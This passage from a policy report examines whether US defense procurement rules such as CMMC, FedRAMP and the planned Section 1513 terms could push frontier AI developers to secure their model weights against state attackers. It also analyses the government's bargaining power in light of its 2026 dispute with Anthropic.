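Partial coverage would matter less if developers responded to government terms by securing everything, much as vendors built accessibility into all their products instead of making a separate federal version. Crowell & Moring expects Section 1513 to influence cybersecurity standards in the general AI market. Freshfields sees a commercial advantage for companies that tailor their product lines to the defense requirements, but that could instead mean keeping a separate line for the government.

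Government clouds are the closest precedent, and they mostly suggest that contract terms would lead developers to build separate government systems. Amazon and Microsoft offer separate government clouds, and Impact Levels 5 and 6 require separation from commercial customers, which a developer cannot achieve by making its public service safer.

Google has gone further toward a shared system. Its Assured Workloads product applies extra controls to government work within Google's ordinary cloud regions, which suggests that a company can meet demanding civilian rules without building a separate government cloud. But customers must choose these controls for their own work, so a developer's public service on the same cloud does not get them automatically.

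Training a second frontier model just for the government would cost far too much, so a developer is much more likely to train one base model, copy it, and adapt the copy on isolated machines. Anthropic likewise built Claude Gov on a commercial model. The government and commercial product lines may therefore run on separate servers but still depend on the same training cluster.

The government can extend its security requirements to commercial models by writing contract terms that cover the training of the base model. The developer would then have to secure the cluster it uses for all its customers' models, which would make those models safer during training. The public copies would still need further protection once they were in use. If the terms begin only when the developer makes the government's copy, the developer can meet them without changing its commercial business.

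Complete separation would also lengthen the delays agencies already face in getting new models onto classified networks. A developer could avoid some of this delay by training its base model under security the government already accepts, because officials would then have less to check in each new version.

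## Have purchasing rules made suppliers secure against state attackers?

Even a contract term that covers the training of the base model works only if the developer follows it and the required measures would stop the attacker. The government's record on both points is discouraging. The Pentagon has imposed cybersecurity terms on its contractors for about a decade, and FedRAMP dates from 2011. Auditors repeatedly found contractors without basic protections that their contracts required, and Chinese state hackers stole data from a Navy contractor and from a cloud service authorized under FedRAMP. The rules probably prevented some other thefts, but nobody has good figures on how many.

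### Compliance on the contractor's word

The Pentagon gave its contractors until December 31, 2017, to meet NIST SP 800-171, the standard for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI) on company computers. Contractors declared their own compliance, according to a timeline by NDIA (2019), a defense industry association. They had to keep a security plan and a list of shortcomings they still meant to fix, but the Pentagon did not routinely check either.

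The *Washington Post* reported in June 2018 that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor that January and February, weeks after the deadline. The files concerned undersea warfare and included material on a secret project called Sea Dragon, yet the contractor kept them on an unclassified network. The stolen data was nearly a third the size of a two-terabyte AI model.

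Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the Pentagon between March 2015 and June 2018, and the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit. The Pentagon's inspector general selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019). FedScoop's *DOD must clear up some cybersecurity rules for contractors, IG audit says* reported that the nine had neglected basic practices such as strong passwords, two-factor authentication and reviews of system activity. Pentagon officials replied that existing regulations kept them from requiring contractors to use strong passwords.

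Later audits found similar problems. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) summarized five audits of 29 contractors, published from 2018 to 2023. Four of the five found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or two-factor authentication, and four found contractors that were slow to identify or fix known weaknesses. In all five, the Pentagon's contracting officials had no process for verifying that contractors met the requirements examined. The auditors made 116 recommendations, and 24 were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

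One of the five concerned AI. The DoD Office of Inspector General's 2020 *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* examined two contractors and four parts of the Pentagon that held data for AI projects. Neither the contractors nor the parts of the Pentagon consistently applied the basic controls that the Pentagon itself advised, and they had gaps in passwords, virus scans, physical security and checks for unusual activity.

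Twenty-nine contractors are too few to estimate a failure rate for an industry of about 200,000 companies. But the auditors tested basic controls and repeatedly found the same ones missing, which left gaps that a criminal could exploit. Private assessors found that none of the companies they examined fully complied, even though those companies knew the rule and wanted to follow it.

The Pentagon first responded with a scoring system. From November 30, 2020, contracting officers making a new award first had to verify that the contractor had assessed itself against the standard. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* noted that the rule did not apply to existing contracts unless a modification extended them.

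### CMMC's eight months

The Pentagon began developing CMMC in 2019 to check what contractors declared. GAO, Congress's audit office, describes three levels in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Companies that handle only routine contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Those with CUI must meet all 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and if the information is defense-related, an outside firm must assess them every three years. For the most critical CUI, government assessors also check 24 requirements from a stricter NIST document, SP 800-172.

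Contractors objected to the first version's complexity and cost, especially the outside assessments. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a CSET study (Schoemaker, 2024), reports that the Pentagon announced a simpler version in November 2021 and cut the number of suppliers that would need an outside assessment from 221,286 to 78,085. CMMC requirements began to enter contracts on November 10, 2025, six years after the work started. The first phase relied mainly on self-assessments. Outside assessments would have become a general requirement a year later, in Phase II, and the last phase would have begun in November 2028.

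Phase II probably could not have started on time. GAO found that by December 2025 there were 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors for roughly 80,000 companies, or about 870 companies per firm. To assess them all within three years, each firm would have had to finish more than one assessment every working day. The government's staff were not ready either. Program officials wanted 70 percent of the relevant purchasing staff to take the new training, which meant about 113,000 people for the introductory course, but only 267 had completed it by September 2025.

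Many contractors were unprepared too. *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026) cited a survey in which 1 percent of contractors felt fully ready for an outside assessment. The company behind the survey sells compliance services, so it had an interest in a low number. MeriTalk reported a later survey in which 63 percent of the contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Nearly all of them had paid for outside help to prepare. If more than a third still failed at first, the assessments were evidently finding problems that the companies had missed.

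### The suspension of July 13, 2026

The Pentagon suspended Phase II four months before it was due to start. *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026), its announcement, attributed the decision to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" that were driving innovative companies out of defense work. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a shortage of assessors. In a companion memo, the Pentagon told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside and government CMMC assessments from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

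Estimates of the cost vary widely. In 2021 the Pentagon expected an assessment to cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. A later draft of the rule estimated a company's yearly cost at about $37,000 for outside assessment and certification and $14,300 for a self-assessment. The Small Business Administration estimated up to about $593,800 for a small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) put the total for small businesses at more than $7 billion.

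Part of the disagreement is probably over which costs to count. Schoemaker noted that the Pentagon's draft left out the cost of installing the security controls. The older clause already required contractors to have these controls, so in theory CMMC added only the cost of proving that they did. But a company that had never installed them had to pay for all of them at once when it first had an honest assessment.

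Contractors must still protect CUI and complete the Phase I self-assessments. The Pentagon said it would also carry out "select government-led assessments" during the review, but it is again relying on most contractors to assess themselves. *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2021), a Pentagon rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, assigns only "Low" confidence to a score that a contractor generates itself.

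A task force had 60 days to recommend reforms. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said in September that more than 1,100 responses had arrived and that over half favored the pause and some degree of reform. She also said that "Compliance doesn't equal security," since an assessment captures a single moment while threats keep changing (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The assessment firms asked how the Pentagon would now know whether contractors were following the rules, and Davies acknowledged that this was unresolved. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer who had led the program in its early years, argued against loosening the standard.

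The task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). No new date for mandatory outside assessments appears to be public.

Davies has a point about assessments every three years, since a developer may train several generations of models in that time. But continuous monitoring would mean more checking, and the Pentagon has so far removed a check without replacing it. Its reasons hardly apply to frontier developers, which are not small businesses and are few enough for government assessors to visit every one. Political pressure may still weaken the rules due under Section 1513. The Pentagon spent six years preparing CMMC, then dropped its central part when suppliers and small-business advocates persuaded officials that it slowed down purchasing. Developers could make the same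 argument about the new rules.

### What have False Claims Act cases achieved?

The threat of a fraud case matters more while outside assessments are suspended. Since October 2021, the Department of Justice has pursued contractors over false statements about cybersecurity under its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. These are some of the settlements it announced over defense and space contracts.

| Contractor | Year | Settlement | What the government alleged |
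|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms |
| Pennsylvania State University | 2024 | $1.25 million | Lacked required controls under 15 contracts and subcontracts |
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Left a false security score uncorrected |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a noncompliant internal system on 29 contracts and subcontracts |
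| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | 2025 | $875,000 | Lacked antivirus software in a laboratory and reported a false score |

MORSECORP's case shows how inaccurate a self-assessment can be. In January 2021 the company gave itself 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant it had hired put the score at −142 in July 2022, but the company didn't correct its entry until June 2023, so the Pentagon relied on a false score for almost two and a half years. The correction came three months after the company received a subpoena.

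Insiders started all five cases by suing on the government's behalf. That supports the idea that employees can uncover violations that inspectors miss, but it also means that enforcement depends on someone being willing to risk their career. The cases usually end years after the violation, and a state attacker could have broken in and left by then.

The five settlements total about $24 million. Raytheon's parent company had revenue of more than $80 billion in 2024, so the $8.4 million settlement was about 0.01% of a year's sales. A court could impose much more, since the law allows triple damages and, as of 2023, up to $27,018 for each false claim. But a large developer that looked only at past settlements might reasonably conclude that a false certificate would cost less than securing its research network.

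In these cases, the government did not have to prove that anyone had stolen data. This is useful because a developer may never detect a theft by a competent intelligence service. The inspector general's staff also helped with five investigations and found unfixed weaknesses in every one. But such cases can only enforce the standard in the contract, so even an honest contractor is exposed if that standard would not stop a state attacker.

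### The 2023 theft from Microsoft's cloud

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people around the world, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The mailboxes were on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, which had FedRAMP authorization.

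The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and private experts, investigated and published its findings in 2024. The hackers had a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that the company's systems use to confirm a user's identity. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it by 2021. The company used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped after the process caused a major outage. A separate flaw let the hackers use this consumer key to open government agencies' mailboxes.

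The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft could not establish how or when the hackers got the key. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, using detailed access logs that came only with a more expensive license. Agencies with the cheaper license had the same FedRAMP-authorized email but could not have seen the intrusion in their own logs.

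FedRAMP authorization covered the email service, and assessors had checked its controls, which include rules on managing keys. The weakness came from a neighboring consumer system, through a connection that Microsoft apparently didn't know about. A better checklist might not have found it. FedRAMP's current scope rule includes anything likely to affect government data, but a provider will leave out a connection it doesn't know about. An AI developer could make the same mistake by overlooking a research tool that still has access to the storage holding its model weights.

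The board recommended that FedRAMP be able to order special reviews of authorized services after serious incidents. Microsoft kept its authorization. Federal agencies depended so heavily on its email that revoking the authorization was not a realistic threat, and they could come to depend on a frontier model in the same way.

This theft is strong evidence that FedRAMP does not make suppliers secure against state attackers. Microsoft has far more security staff than most AI developers and years of experience with federal assessments, yet a state group defeated its defenses with a seven-year-old key. But this was one theft from one company, and the hackers took messages rather than a multi-terabyte file.

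### What working regimes have in common

Mitch and colleagues studied American rules that require private organizations to protect dangerous or sensitive things. They identified four elements that such rules need: an overseer with enough authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and penalties or lost benefits for organizations that don't comply. When one element was weak, fewer organizations complied and security gaps were more common.

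| Regime | What it protects | Weakness that the study reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical facility standards | Plants with high-risk chemicals | Cybersecurity guidance went more than ten years without an update; legal authority lapsed in 2023 |
| Electric grid standards | The bulk power system | Some companies ignored the rules until a 2005 law added penalties |
| HIPAA | Patients' health information | Investigators fell by 30 percent from 2010 to 2023 while incidents rose |
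| Payment card standard | Card data | Some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses |
| FedRAMP | Agencies' data in the cloud | Delays led some agencies to use unauthorized services |

Nuclear power has the strongest arrangement, because an operator needs a federal license to run a plant at all. Congress gave the regulator that power because a failure could harm people far beyond the plant. Mitch and colleagues point out that a company has too little reason to prevent harm that falls mostly on others, and the same is true of stolen model weights. If a foreign state copies a developer's model, the developer loses some revenue, while the public bears the military consequences. A purchasing rule can penalize the developer only by taking away government business.

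CMMC had clear requirements and, on paper, serious penalties under the False Claims Act. Verification was its weakest part, because there were too few assessors and the Pentagon suspended the assessments before they became a general requirement. FedRAMP does verify compliance, but it relies on assessors whom the provider pays.

The study does not show which regime produced the best security, because organizations publish little about how well they resist attack. It measures success mostly by whether organizations adopt the rules, so a regime can score well even if those organizations remain vulnerable to state attackers.

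Schoemaker drew five lessons for AI from cybersecurity purchasing. Agencies should match requirements to the risk of each system and reserve costly audits for systems whose failure would do serious harm. They should train their purchasing staff. Outside auditors can make up for a lack of government experts, but the government should make the final decision. Contracts should also require suppliers to report incidents. He was writing about the risks of AI in general, not weight theft. Events in the two years since have mostly supported his advice, as the Pentagon ran short of both auditors and trained staff. If the government followed his advice to base the level of checking on risk, it would first inspect the few developers with the most capable models.

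### Would full compliance stop a state attacker?

Among the unclassified rules, only SP 800-172 is written with state attackers in mind. It adds 35 requirements to SP 800-171 to protect against "advanced persistent threats", the usual term for skilled, patient attackers who often work for a state. FedRAMP High and the rules for classified systems base the level of protection on how sensitive the data is.

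RAND's 2024 report on model weights instead based its recommendations on the attackers that developers might face. It recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and run programs to detect insider threats. To defend against the most capable states, it also recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, physical limits on how much data can leave, and special hardware that lets a model answer questions without exposing its weights.

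The table compares the rules with those measures. The last column is a rough judgment about the systems each rule covers, not the rest of the company, and assumes full compliance.

| Rule | Insiders | Hardware supply chain | Isolation of weights | Closest RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171, as the Pentagon applies it | Screening before access; awareness training | No category for it | Firewalls and controlled connections | About SL2 |
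| SP 800-172, as CMMC's top level uses it | Adds action on adverse information about staff | Adds a plan for supply-chain risks | Adds physical or logical separation | Parts of SL3 |
| FedRAMP High | Screening and close control of accounts | Plan and checks on suppliers | Separation inside a connected cloud | Parts of SL3 |
| Classified systems, such as Impact Level 6 | Background investigations and clearances | Closer review of equipment and suppliers | Closed network | SL3, with parts of SL4 |
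| RAND's measures for the top levels | Very few people with access, under strict controls | Defenses against tampered equipment | Isolated networks, capped outflow, special hardware | SL4 to SL5 |

The unclassified rules fall furthest short on isolation. They let a company connect a protected system to the internet as long as it controls the connection. That is reasonable for documents, which staff have to send and receive, but much less suitable for weights, which rarely need to leave in bulk. A cap on outgoing data would therefore place little burden on the developer, but none of the unclassified rules requires one.

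The rules are nearly as weak against insiders. SP 800-171 has only two requirements on personnel security: screen people before giving them access, and protect systems when they leave or transfer. Ordinary screening is unlikely to expose an engineer whom a foreign service recruits years later. SP 800-172 has a more useful safeguard, requiring two people to authorize sensitive operations, and also calls for enhanced, continuing personnel screening. But the Pentagon adopted only 24 of the document's 35 requirements for CMMC's top level, and it left out both of these. An engineer with valid access could therefore copy weights without a second person's approval on a system that met that level. Anthropic's own policy is stricter on this point, requiring a second employee to approve access to weights.

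Clearances help more, but they are required only for classified work. No purchasing rule for unclassified work restricts staff nearly as much as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought a developer could need to against the strongest states.

Hardware is the hardest part to judge. A state could alter servers, chips or the low-level software that controls them before they reach the data center. The version of SP 800-171 that the Pentagon applies has no category for supply-chain risk, although NIST added one in its 2024 revision. The stricter rules mainly require a company to plan for such risks and vet its suppliers. A developer can do both carefully and still be unable to inspect the inside of tens of thousands of AI chips. In 2024, companies could not buy the special hardware that RAND described, so a contract could not simply have required it.

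The comparison is most reliable for the unclassified rules, since the thefts from the Navy contractor and Microsoft show that states can get past commercial defenses. It is least reliable for classified systems and RAND's top levels, because few state attacks of that kind become public.

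## How much bargaining power does the government have over frontier developers?

Security rules strict enough to stop a state attacker would cost a frontier developer far more than the rules it follows now. The developer could avoid this expense by not selling to the government, and it would lose little revenue. But the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic showed that officials can threaten a developer with much more than a lost contract, and that a developer may still refuse their demands.

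### What the contracts are worth

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year. At that rate, payments under the agreement would average at most about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The Pentagon had committed about $2 million of the $200 million when it made the award.

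The award was a larger share of Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so $100 million a year would have been about 1.8% of its annualized revenue. OpenAI's award had the same ceiling but was originally due to last only about a year. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue had reached a rate of $10 billion a year, so the most it could receive under the award was about 2% of that. The sum was trivial relative to Google's revenue from the start.

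Accepting a strict security rule could also reduce a developer's revenue. If the rule slowed Anthropic's work enough to cut its revenue by 1%, the company would lose $680 million a year, almost seven times the most the Pentagon could pay. But Anthropic can afford better security without the government's help. It had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public.

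Total federal spending on frontier models is hard to calculate because much of the money passes through cloud providers and resellers. The best public clue to how much developers depend on it comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company had a reason to give a high figure, but the government offered no evidence against it. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most that Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon could pay per year on average. Most of the money at stake therefore comes from companies that work for the government, rather than from that agreement.

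### What a developer gains or risks besides revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of access for $1, so developers evidently want government customers for reasons other than immediate revenue. Some of those reasons could also persuade a developer to accept security terms.

Access to classified work is valuable to keep because it is hard to get. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting. A developer with a clearance can compete for work that most technology companies can't bid on, and its cleared staff can receive government warnings about foreign spies.

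Government approval can also reassure other customers. Tillipman expects a developer to gain a credential by putting its model through the government's testing, because agencies generally can't assess a frontier model themselves. Banks and hospitals, which must satisfy their own regulators, might give such a credential similar weight. Government disapproval can likewise put customers off. After the Pentagon turned against Anthropic, more than 100 business customers contacted the company with fears and doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

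The government also has powers that don't depend on buying anything. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might force it to supply its model without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry to meet national defense needs. In June, the government used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market temporarily. The June memorandum, NSPM-11, also lets agencies end contracts over repeated conduct that violates its policies.

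Anthropic treats these powers as a business risk. It warned in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes toward the company could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists the Pentagon among the risks the company disclosed to investors.

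### How the Anthropic dispute unfolded

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used its model.

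Hegseth signed the formal supply chain risk designation on March 3, 2026, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Many reports date the designation to February 27, when he announced it online. The dates below come mainly from the California court's August ruling and the docket summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
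|---|---|
| January 9 | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into all Pentagon contracts for AI services |
| February 24 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Anthropic publicly refuses |
| February 27 | President Trump tells every agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth announces the designation; OpenAI signs its amendment for classified networks |
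| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two separate laws |
| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in the D.C. Circuit |
| March 26 | The California court blocks the ban and one of the designations |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the other designation |
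| August 27 | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the designation before it, by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

The date of the removal order remains uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a blog post based on the D.C. Circuit's opinion, puts it on March 6.

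Hegseth went beyond ending a contract by announcing that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have included work unrelated to defense. Anthropic was supposed to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while officials found replacements.

The Pentagon kept negotiating even so. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, its technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 2, Michael had signed a memo calling the company an unacceptable national security threat.

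### Two courts, two answers

The courts disagreed about the designations partly because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges under them go to different courts.

The California case concerned a procurement law that lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The law defines supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert those systems. Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit the definition and that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The law allows a designation only if no less intrusive measures are reasonably available, but nothing in the record described which ones the Pentagon had considered. Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had denied it a fair process beforehand.

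The government changed its account of the danger during the case. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic then provided evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. The government argued instead that the company might deliver a poisoned update. It conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

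The D.C. Circuit considered the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition of supply chain risk. Anthropic argued that this law, too, was meant for hostile actors. The majority held that bad intent isn't required and that the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces the restrictions in its contract isn't the kind of risk Congress had in mind.

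CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warned that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. By contrast, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Judge Lin had discounted what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier of mission-critical AI.

| Government measure | Status in late 2026 | Could officials use it over weak security? |
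|---|---|---|
| Buy from a different developer | Lawful; nobody disputes it | Yes |
| Exclude a developer's models from Pentagon systems, including contractors' work on them | Upheld, but Anthropic has asked for a rehearing | Probably, if the weakness endangers those systems |
| Order every agency to stop using the models | California court ruled against it | Untested; the court objected to retaliation and lack of fair process |
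| Forbid military contractors any dealings with the developer | California court ruled it unlawful | Not under the law that Hegseth cited |

The last column is an inference, because neither case concerned a developer's security. The 2018 law covers manipulation that disrupts how a product works. If a developer's poor security let a foreign state tamper with the Pentagon's model in this way, the law would apply even on Judge Henderson's narrower reading, because the foreign state would be the hostile actor. Theft fits the law less well because it doesn't disrupt how the model works, so the Pentagon would probably have a stronger case for excluding a developer over the risk of sabotage than over the risk of theft.

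The government's bargaining position could still change, because Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to revisit the September ruling. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

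### What the dispute cost each side

Anthropic lost its military business but hasn't suffered the multibillion-dollar loss it feared. The government pointed out in court that the company's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts were still in place. Judge Lin attributed this to her March order, which had blocked the ban within a month. Anthropic's large revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how it would have coped with the full ban.

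Most of the government's leverage came from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers. A developer can easily replace $100 million a year in revenue, but not every customer that also works for the military. The order forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic was the harshest part of the penalty and has the weakest legal basis. Still, those customers became nervous as soon as Hegseth announced it, months before any court had finished deciding whether it was lawful.

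The ban also hurt the Pentagon, because the military couldn't replace Claude overnight. Hegseth had said in the February meeting that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". According to *The Intercept*, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's technology in its bombing of Iran despite the ban. News reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. That month, Amodei discussed collaborating on Mythos with senior White House officials.

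Moving classified work to other suppliers took more than six months. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of it by September 10 and that he expected to finish by the end of that month. He said the military's work on the Maven Smart System and with Palantir had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Michael had an obvious interest in describing the change as a success. But the Pentagon managed to replace the supplier it had depended on, which makes its next threat to do so more credible.

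Anthropic's competitors made that possible. Hegseth told the company in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI signed on the day of the deadline, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Google and xAI reached agreements soon afterward, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for classified networks. The Pentagon had said publicly that it needed full access for every lawful purpose. OpenAI says its signed agreement still rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon may not have received everything it demanded from Anthropic.

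The Pentagon is not known to have pressed any developer to protect its weights as hard as it pressed Anthropic to accept "any lawful use" language. Hegseth ordered that language into contracts three weeks after Congress had told him, in Section 1513, to write security requirements for AI contractors. He then used a supply chain law, a threat of compulsion and a public ultimatum to try to get Anthropic to accept it. According to an undisputed account of the February meeting, he didn't say that Anthropic's models were insecure.

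### Would a security demand meet the same resistance?

A developer would probably resist a security demand less openly than Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused those terms because it believed that dropping its last two restrictions would contradict the company's founding purpose. It has no such objection to guarding its weights, but it has said it fears falling behind if it alone adopts state-level security. The Pentagon could remove much of that fear by putting the same requirement in every frontier developer's contract, but there is no sign that any developer has asked it to.

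A developer that refused security requirements would also have fewer allies than Anthropic had. Those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic included employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges, and retired senior military officers. They seem unlikely to support a company that wouldn't protect its models from Chinese spies.

How hard a developer resisted would depend on the measure. Most would gladly accept warnings about foreign spies or free help with vetting staff. A cap on outgoing data or a second person's approval for copying weights should also meet little resistance, since Anthropic already uses both. Developers would object more to isolated research networks and strict limits on what each employee may know, because these slow down research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan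 fails. A company that believes this has a strong reason to oppose rules that slow its experiments, even if it wants better security.

Developers would be more likely to weaken a costly security rule than to refuse it. According to Tillipman, President Trump rejected an earlier draft of the June order on testing frontier models after his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders objected by phone. That draft gave the government up to 90 days of early access to new models, and the version he signed twelve days later allowed 30. OpenAI and Anthropic praised the signed order. Contractors had a similar effect on CMMC by objecting to its cost for years.

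Quiet bargaining of this kind may be harder for the Pentagon to overcome than Anthropic's public refusal was. Officials could answer a refusal by switching suppliers, but that won't work if every supplier agrees in principle and then asks for later deadlines and more exceptions. Judge Lin's ruling also protects a developer that objects publicly. Officials could decline to buy from a company that rejected a security clause, but they would risk another defeat in court if they punished it for criticizing the clause.

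### Competition and the rush for new models

Competition helps a buyer get any term that at least one good supplier will accept. The Pentagon could insist on "any lawful use" because OpenAI, Google and xAI were ready to take over Anthropic's work, and each could gain business by agreeing first.

Protection against state attackers is different, because no frontier developer can currently provide it. If the Pentagon required SL4 next month, it would have to exclude at least OpenAI and Anthropic, and there is no reason to think that Google or xAI could do much better. The Pentagon could instead ask for improvements over several years, but its threat to buy elsewhere would be credible only if one supplier moved well ahead of the others.

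No developer has much reason to get ahead of the others on security while the Pentagon gives contracts to every major developer willing to accept its terms for using their models. A developer that spent heavily on security could even lose business if its competitors released better models in the meantime.

The Pentagon's wish for several suppliers both strengthens and weakens its bargaining power. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, since any developer can fall behind. With several models on its networks, the Pentagon can drop one developer without disrupting much of its work, which gives it more leverage over that developer. But officials who have just lost Anthropic will be reluctant to exclude a second company over security, and the remaining suppliers know this.

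The Pentagon's hurry to get new models weakens its position further. Michael said that the leading model changes "every month", and maybe every week, so the developer of the best one can expect officials to want it immediately. Government users add to the pressure. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude on a home computer would take four hours on government systems, where there was no way to build AI agents or connect the model to an inbox. People who already find the government's tools too limited are unlikely to welcome a longer wait for the next model.

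The Pentagon has long courted technology companies that can do without its business. Several administrations have tried to persuade developers of new technology to bid for defense work, with mixed results, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). Officials who spend years removing obstacles for such companies tend to see a demanding security requirement as another one.

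Individual officials also have an incentive not to delay purchases over security. A program manager who delays a model until its developer improves security will immediately hear complaints from users and superiors, and if the delay prevents a theft, probably nobody will know. If the manager instead buys the model without delay and a foreign state steals the weights from the developer's research cluster two years later, few people will blame the office that bought it, especially if the office's own copy was safe.

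## How could a security clause be written, and what are the objections?

If a standard clause required every frontier developer to protect its weights, individual program managers would no longer have to decide whether to delay a purchase over security. No such clause is public yet. Members of Congress proposed several related terms in 2026, but most would require developers to report thefts and describe their security rather than meet a particular level of security.

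### The reporting clause in S. 4656

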